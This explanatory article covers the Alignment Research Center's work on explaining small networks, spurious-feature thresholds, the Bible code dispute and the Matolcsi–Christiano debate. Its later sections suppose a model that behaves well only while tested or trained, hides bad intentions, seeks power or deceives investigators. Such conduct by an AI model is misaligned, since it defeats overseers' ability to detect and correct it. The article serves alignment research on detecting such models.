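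ARC's ambitions go much further. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is bold, since it implies that you could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. ARC is still working on the random case. In 2026, it announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks, and its partner AIcrowd describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

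### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

To find out how hard this is, ARC trained some of the smallest networks that do anything interesting. The collection, *AlgZoo* (early 2026), contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest take in a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It scores each position and picks the one with the higher score. For inputs x and y, the difference between the scores is ax − by, where a and b are positive and depend on which of six regions the point (x, y) lies in.

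In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of a and b is larger. The other two regions contain the line x = y, so there a and b have to be almost equal, and they differ by about one part in 2^11. The network is therefore wrong only in a thin sliver next to the line. The sliver's area predicts an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

ARC then adds up the surprise, counting 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparison of a with b in the first four regions, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. Training probably had to select for a and b being nearly equal, so 40 bits is a plausible estimate of how much selection it applied. By this standard, ARC considers the network fully understood.

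This explanation goes through the regions one by one, which would not work for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon take far more bits than the weights contain.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate of the accuracy is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure in this case.

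ARC got stuck trying to explain a 432-parameter network that picks the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It worked out what five of the network's 16 internal neurons do. Two of them together track the largest number so far, and others calculate what the largest would be if one particular number were left out. This helps because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is removed. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needed 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have too many connections to separate in this way.

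After ARC published the problem, a reader found a formula that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in some of the neurons. It used the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared. The reader said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. The formula came from observing the neurons, while ARC wants an accuracy estimate that someone could deduce from the weights.

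ARC would consider estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does a major breakthrough. A full explanation in bits would be even harder. Large language models can easily do the same task, so people who hope to understand those models completely should at least be able to explain a network with 432 parameters.

### How to describe structure

For larger networks, even the form an explanation should take is unclear. The Alignment Research Center currently draws on an idea called sophistication, which measures only the information that describes an object's pattern, whereas Kolmogorov complexity also includes all of its random details. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks typical.

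The Boolean circuit has 45 yes-or-no choices. The pattern determines 23 of them, and the other 22 look random. The description "the bottom half is the negation of the top half, and an OR gate joins them" therefore fits 2^22 circuits, and this one is typical of them. A circuit with 45 random choices takes more information to reproduce but has lower sophistication, because "any circuit of this shape" already describes everything interesting about it.

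For a neural network, the set could be a probability distribution over weights. If the trained weights looked like a typical draw from that distribution, one might estimate the network's behaviour in much the same way as for random weights. Hilton doubts this works exactly as stated, because a network might start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. Its later behaviour could then depend on a pattern in the result that a description of the weights would not reveal.

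Computing time is another difficulty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, without human games. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed is therefore enough to reproduce its network exactly. But running that program means repeating the whole training, and reading it tells us almost nothing about how AlphaZero chooses a move.

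The Alignment Research Center suggests that the advice for AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with this short but very slow one, each longer and faster than the last. The Center hopes that the faster programs would contain what AlphaZero had learned in a form that an estimation algorithm could use in a reasonable time.

The researcher who described these proposals in 2026 called many of the thoughts in this part of the plan "half-baked", partly because ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial case. The 10-parameter network is presumably too simple to count as one.

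Because scrambling can hide a program's structure, ARC wants to observe training as it happens. ARC has a version of the matching sampling principle for this, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes about as long. If it took exactly as long, running both would take twice as much computation as training alone.

Watching the training could also reveal when there is nothing to explain. Suppose training consisted of trying a huge number of random networks and keeping the one with the most extreme average output. The second algorithm could record this selection, and the estimate could account for it. But nobody who saw only the finished weights could verify the record, because the network would have no structure that made its output extreme.

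## A large language model: when too many properties could have been noticed

If we test enough random networks, we will eventually find one whose average output is extreme by chance. Testing enough properties of a single network can mislead us in the same way, and a large language model has far more properties to test than a circuit with 48 wires.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has found ten million features in a language model, and a researcher wants to know which of them track which of 100,000 concepts, such as France or sarcasm. The researcher tests each concept with 20 short texts, ten about the concept and ten about something else. A feature matches the concept if it is active on all ten texts about the concept and none of the other ten. Under the null model, each feature is active on each text with probability one half, independently of everything else. A given feature then matches a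 given concept with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million.

There are 10^12 ways to pair a feature with a concept, so about a million pairs should match by chance, or nearly ten for each concept. Anyone looking for a deception feature would probably find several, each with 20 bits of surprise, even if none of them had anything to do with deception.

ARC's example of a thousand possibilities, each with a 1% chance, is the same calculation with 10 bits of choice instead of 40. Hilton turns the calculation into a general standard, under which a property that takes n bits of choice to state needs a reason only when its probability is far below 2^-n.

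The critic who had cited Wolfram against ARC doubted that anything except mathematicians' taste could separate the cases that need a reason from those that don't. One of the critic's examples was a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by the same rule) that takes 15,000 bits to specify and is still running after 15,000 steps. By Hilton's standard, this would need a reason only if its probability under the null model were far below 2^-15,000, and nothing suggests that it is.

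### A threshold based on description length

To turn Hilton's standard into a rule, we fix a language for describing properties before we look at the network. At most 2^L properties have a description of exactly L bits, so we demand a reason for such a property only if its probability under the null model is at most 2^-(L+k), where k is a safety margin.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events depend on each other. Therefore

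probability that any such property holds by chance ≤ 2^L × 2^-(L+k) = 2^-k.

With L = 40 and k = 20, there are up to 1.1 trillion descriptions. We require an explanation for a property only if its probability is at most 2^-60, or about one in 10^18. The chance that at least one property on the list passes this test by luck is at most 2^-20, or about one in a million.

Naming one of the 10^12 pairs of features and concepts takes just under 40 bits, so a match on 20 texts falls far short of the threshold. With 60 texts for each concept, 30 of them relevant, a chance match has probability 2^-60. The expected number of chance matches among all the pairs drops from about a million to less than one in a million. A feature that tracks France would still match. Adding texts makes a real match less likely to arise by chance without lengthening its description, which is why the threshold is practical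 for language models.

A researcher could also add the extra texts later, by searching for matches on 20 texts and then testing the million or so results on 40 new ones. If the researcher names one feature and one concept before running any test, there is no choice to account for, so L is zero and a match on 20 texts already leaves a margin of 20 bits.

Using a single value of L for every property is needlessly strict, because a very simple property then has to be as improbable as a complicated one. We can avoid this with a language in which no description is the beginning of another, just as no telephone number is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin to produce a long string of bits, the string starts with a particular L-bit description with probability 2^-L. It can't start with two different descriptions, so the probabilities of all the descriptions add up to at most 1. We can therefore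 give each property its own threshold of 2^-(L+k), where L is now the length of that property's description, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 2^-k.

With k = 20, a property that takes 10 bits to state now needs only 30 bits of surprise, while one that takes 40 bits still needs 60. This quantifies Gowers's condition that a miracle must have a very simple description, since each extra bit of description raises the required surprise by one bit. Searching many networks also raises the threshold, as it did for the network that ignored its switch.

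### How the rule goes wrong

The guarantee no longer holds if we choose the language after looking. Suppose a feature is active on a strange mixture of 30 of the 60 texts. We could coin a word for whatever those texts have in common and say that the feature matches a concept with a one-word name. But defining the word for an arbitrary mixture takes about 60 bits, so the match is no longer surprising, as with the machine built to print one particular jumble.

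Small extensions of the language can also add chance matches. Suppose we count a match when *exactly one* of two features is active on each relevant text, and both or neither on the others. There are about 5 × 10^18 ways to choose two features and a concept, so we should expect about four to match on all 60 texts by chance.

An unrecorded search has the same effect. A researcher might try ten layers of the network, ten definitions of "active" and ten ways of selecting the texts, then publish only the best of the thousand results. This search reduces the real margin from 20 bits to 10, but a reader can't know this.

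The worst problem is a wrong null model, because no margin can correct for it. Texts about France tend to contain the word "France", and even a transformer with random weights has features that track single words. The coin-toss model gives a match on all 60 texts a probability of 2^-60, but such matches may be common in untrained networks. Requiring 100 bits instead of 60 wouldn't help, because it would only add more texts that the feature would also match.

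### The Bible code

The same problems arose in a dispute about the Book of Genesis. If we remove the spaces from a text and read letters at a fixed spacing, such as every 50th letter, we will sometimes find a word. These words are called equidistant letter sequences, and every long text contains them. For example, if we wrap the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs by post, around a cylinder with 158 letters per turn, "mail" and "bombs" lie close together.

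In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (1994), Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg claimed that words with related meanings lie closer together in the Hebrew text than chance would allow. They took the names of 32 famous rabbis, who all lived long after Genesis was written, and the dates of their births or deaths. They used a formula to measure how close each rabbi's names were to his dates. Then they shuffled the dates among the rabbis a million times and counted how often a random pairing gave a closer match than the true one.

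The true pairing ranked in the top four in a million on the best of four measures. Multiplying by four to allow for the choice of measure gives one in 60,000 (about 16 bits), which the abstract rounds to 0.00002. This correction is the description-length rule with L = 2, because naming one of four measures takes two bits.

But there were many other choices. McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues point out in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999) that famous rabbis have many names, just as John F. Kennedy is also Jack Kennedy, JFK and Mr President. Witztum and his co-authors used far less than half of the possible names, and the result was extremely sensitive to which ones they used. A single name out of 102 made the result ten times stronger, and removing the five most influential names made it 860 times weaker, a loss of nearly 10 of the 16 bits. Removing the four most influential rabbis changed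 the probability from one in 60,000 to one in 30.

The 32 rabbis were a second list, compiled after the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a fresh test. Defenders of the code argued that the rules from the first list left too little freedom to produce such a strong result. Bar-Natan and McKay (1997) answered in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"* by finding the same rabbis in a Hebrew translation of the novel. They kept 83 of the names, dropped 20 and added 29, often replacing one accepted spelling with another. The new list gave a result of one in a million in the novel's first 78,064 letters, the same length as Genesis, but nothing of interest in Genesis itself.

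Specifying which 20 names to drop from a list of about a hundred takes around 70 bits. Many of those deletions would have been hard to defend, so the real freedom of choice was smaller, but anything above 20 bits could explain the result, which was only 20 bits surprising.

Witztum objected that strict rules had governed the original names and that the new list broke them. But most of these rules first appeared nine or ten years after the lists, in a letter by the scholar credited with the original list. By then, nobody could tell whether the rules had guided the choices or only justified them afterwards. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar who examined both lists, found "no essential difference" in quality, and another expert called them "equally appalling".

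McKay and colleagues have only indirect evidence of a bias. They do not say how one might have arisen, and nobody has a record of any search through possible names. There are at least eight ways to write a Hebrew date, and the original study used three. Each of those three gives a strong result on at least one of the two lists of rabbis, but none of the other five gives a result below 0.046 on either list. McKay and colleagues also made many small changes to the way the study measured distance, and only a few of them strengthened the result. There is no obvious reason why a real code would depend on so many arbitrary choices.

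McKay and colleagues also noticed that the two lists had almost identical overall scores, 1.29 × 10^-9 and 1.15 × 10^-9. When they divided the 66 rabbis at random into two lists of the same sizes, the scores typically differed by a factor of about 700 and were this close less than 1% of the time. They warn against reading too much into the agreement, which they spotted after the fact, though it might suggest that someone had adjusted the second list until its score matched the first. The warning is sensible, because a 1% coincidence carries less than 7 bits, and a critic who studies a paper for years can notice many more than a hundred things.

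The null model was also flawed. Rabbis differ in how many names and dates they have, so some pairings produce more pairs of words to compare than others. The true pairing produced more word pairs than about 98% of the random pairings, which affects the test but is unrelated to the text of Genesis. McKay and colleagues could not show that this accounted for the result. The result was hundreds of times weaker under a different shuffling test that Diaconis had proposed.

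The most convincing evidence came from new lists. Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history, chose names for the same 32 rabbis without seeing the original selection, and the best of the four measures gave 0.233. His list for 26 rabbis that neither side had used before gave 0.404. A third list, which followed the practices of the very first list, gave 0.254. After he revised it to match the original style more closely, the result was still only 0.066, even though the original researchers had chosen the test.

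### Correlations that must exist

The Bible code depended on someone choosing which words to look for. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2017) proves more generally that any sufficiently large database must contain arbitrary correlations simply because of its size. Part of the argument uses Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that every large enough object must contain.

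A simple theorem of this kind is about equal spacing, as in the Bible code. Any nine coin tosses in a row include three that are equally spaced and have the same result, such as the second, fifth and eighth. Any 1,132 tosses in a row include six.

Such a pattern is certain to exist, so finding one is no surprise. A particular set of six tosses has only a one in 32 chance of agreeing, but 1,132 tosses contain 127,577 equally spaced sets of six. Chance alone should make about 4,000 of them agree, whereas the theorem guarantees only one. In a search through data, luck therefore produces many more false patterns than mathematical necessity does.

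Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations are spurious, since randomly generated databases contain them too. They use this to reject the idea that enough data could make scientific theories unnecessary. If the null model is right, random data would almost never contain a correlation that passes the description-length threshold, so their result does not make every correlation in a real dataset suspect.

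A language model can learn an accidental correlation in its training text as easily as a meaningful one. Its weights then contain structure that produces the resulting behaviour, but the correlation itself may have no further explanation.

### "Barack" and "Obama"

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He then wrote a series of posts about the obstacles to its plans, which ARC publicised. He worried most that some of a language model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model.

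If we give the language model GPT-2 the word "Barack", it continues with "Obama". We could trace the mechanism through the weights, but that would not explain why this name follows that one. The explanation involves the 2008 election, the politics of the time and eventually the whole history of the world. Matolcsi argues that, for the network, the pairing is just a fact about the training text, or what he calls an empirical regularity.

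The description-length threshold cannot identify such facts. "Obama follows Barack" is a very short description, and a random network would almost never make this prediction reliably, so the property easily passes the test even though part of the reason for it lies outside the network.

ARC hopes to use explanations to detect a model that behaves well during testing only because it is waiting for a chance to do something else. If a model always behaves nicely when asked, and we accept this as one more regularity in the training data, we have not explained whether the good behaviour will last. Matolcsi sees no clear line between this case, which must have an explanation, and "Obama", which needs none.

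In one of his intermediate cases, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that simply listed them. But an algorithm that looked for such explanations might end up rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This could take any amount of computation, and the algorithm might run out before it reached anything dangerous.

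ARC answered at the time that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model has. Matolcsi could not see how to make this precise. It makes little sense to talk about what a tiny network understands when all it does is find the second-largest of ten numbers. For a model that runs code or searches the internet, an explanation of its success also has to cover why those tools work.

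One reader suggested that training already solves this problem. A language model has to memorise some facts and derive others, and nobody specifies which. A search for explanations could balance the two in the same way. Matolcsi replied that training allocates a model's capacity to whatever improves its performance. Hidden bad intentions may not affect performance, so an explanation built on the same principle could leave them out.

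If a second network generates the inputs from random numbers, every question about the first network's behaviour becomes purely mathematical. But the second network had to be trained on real text, so it now contains the unexplained facts. An ARC researcher eventually agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities.

### ARC's answer

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, responded to Matolcsi that year with a much bolder position. ARC had previously been willing to treat some facts about computation as unexplained regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Christiano worried that "the model tells the truth" might then count as one too.

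ARC now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, given two chess programs, it should be possible to calculate how much less likely one is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing many games. The refutation of ARC's general conjecture about beating sampling does not rule this out for chess. ARC allows for unexplained facts only in input data from a source that nobody can describe completely, such as human writing.

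Christiano distinguishes the "Obama" case from good behaviour by how long a fact we would have to accept in each. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model. If "this model always behaves nicely" were a basic fact about the data, the world would have to supply only inputs on which this particular model behaves nicely. Stating that fact means describing the model, so it is about as long as the model. We would reject it under any method that favours short hypotheses.

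The explanation has to show how the weights turn an input into a reply. The fact that the replies in the training data are helpful is shorter, but it doesn't show this. A model that is helpful for its own sake and one that is helpful only while it believes it is in training may fit the same data, but their weights should lead us to predict different behavior after training ends.

The new plan also changes what an explanation is for. Let X be a quantity we want to know, such as how often a model gives a certain answer. ARC imagines a family of estimates

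G_m(X | π),

where π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation available. If X concerns a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π, also with about a trillion parameters, that helps with any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need up to n more bits of advice.

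The extra n bits follow the same logic as the description-length threshold. About a trillion questions take 40 bits to state. Even if π captured everything the network had learned, some of the answers would be far from the estimates by chance. Picking out the question with the worst estimate is a 40-bit choice, which the extra 40 bits of advice allow for.

This removes the need to decide in advance which parts of a network are worth explaining. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says the aim is to capture all the structure a model has learned. The model's behaviour also contains exponentially many unstructured details, too many for any explanation to list. The estimates would get these details right only gradually, as m increases.

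For the data, someone still has to decide which facts about the world to include. Christiano plans to learn them as the model does, by training on prediction, and to aim for roughly the same facts. If a model had stored the falling apples and the orbiting Moon separately, the explanation could presumably do so too, without rediscovering gravity. Facts about tools, such as that a calculator gives correct answers, would be learned the same way.

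People would not be able to read the explanation. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano was asked how the explanation could reveal that a chess program had stopped trying. He replied that the word "trying" would never appear, but the estimated probability of winning would fall in the games where the program was not trying. To detect an attempt to seize power, one could ask how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something badly wrong. Christiano admits that this fails if the model can also deceive the investigators.

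Another commenter objected that nothing in the weights determines which properties matter to people. A complete account of the computation would not tell us whether an action was manipulation or legitimate persuasion, because that depends on what the people involved wanted and knew. This is a fair criticism of the plan. The threshold can show that a property needs a reason, and the estimates might show what follows from that reason, but people have to choose which properties to investigate.

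### What nobody has tested

Christiano's plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi's estimate in 2025 was close to zero.

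Matolcsi's most worrying example for the first bet is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that whenever n is a multiple of 4, there is an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For n = 20, two random rows agree in exactly half their places with probability 0.176. If we treat the 190 pairs of rows as independent, a random table has this property with probability about 2^-476. There are only 2^400 tables of this size, so the expected number with the property is about 2^-76.

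Yet such tables exist, and a known recipe builds one with 20 rows using remainders after division by 19. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, but nobody at ARC had found a simple argument that covers every multiple of 4. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

ARC has barely tested the second bet, because it is still working on the small AlgZoo networks. Christiano expects a chess program to be about as hard to explain as a language model, although the chess program avoids the problem of unknown data. ARC has also put off testing whether it can separate facts about data from facts about computation. Christiano thinks ARC could do this test fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

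Matolcsi said he would change his mind if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. He would be extremely impressed, and would hope that the method could extend to models trained on real data. An explanation of only one kind of network, such as those that find the second-largest number, would persuade him much less. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
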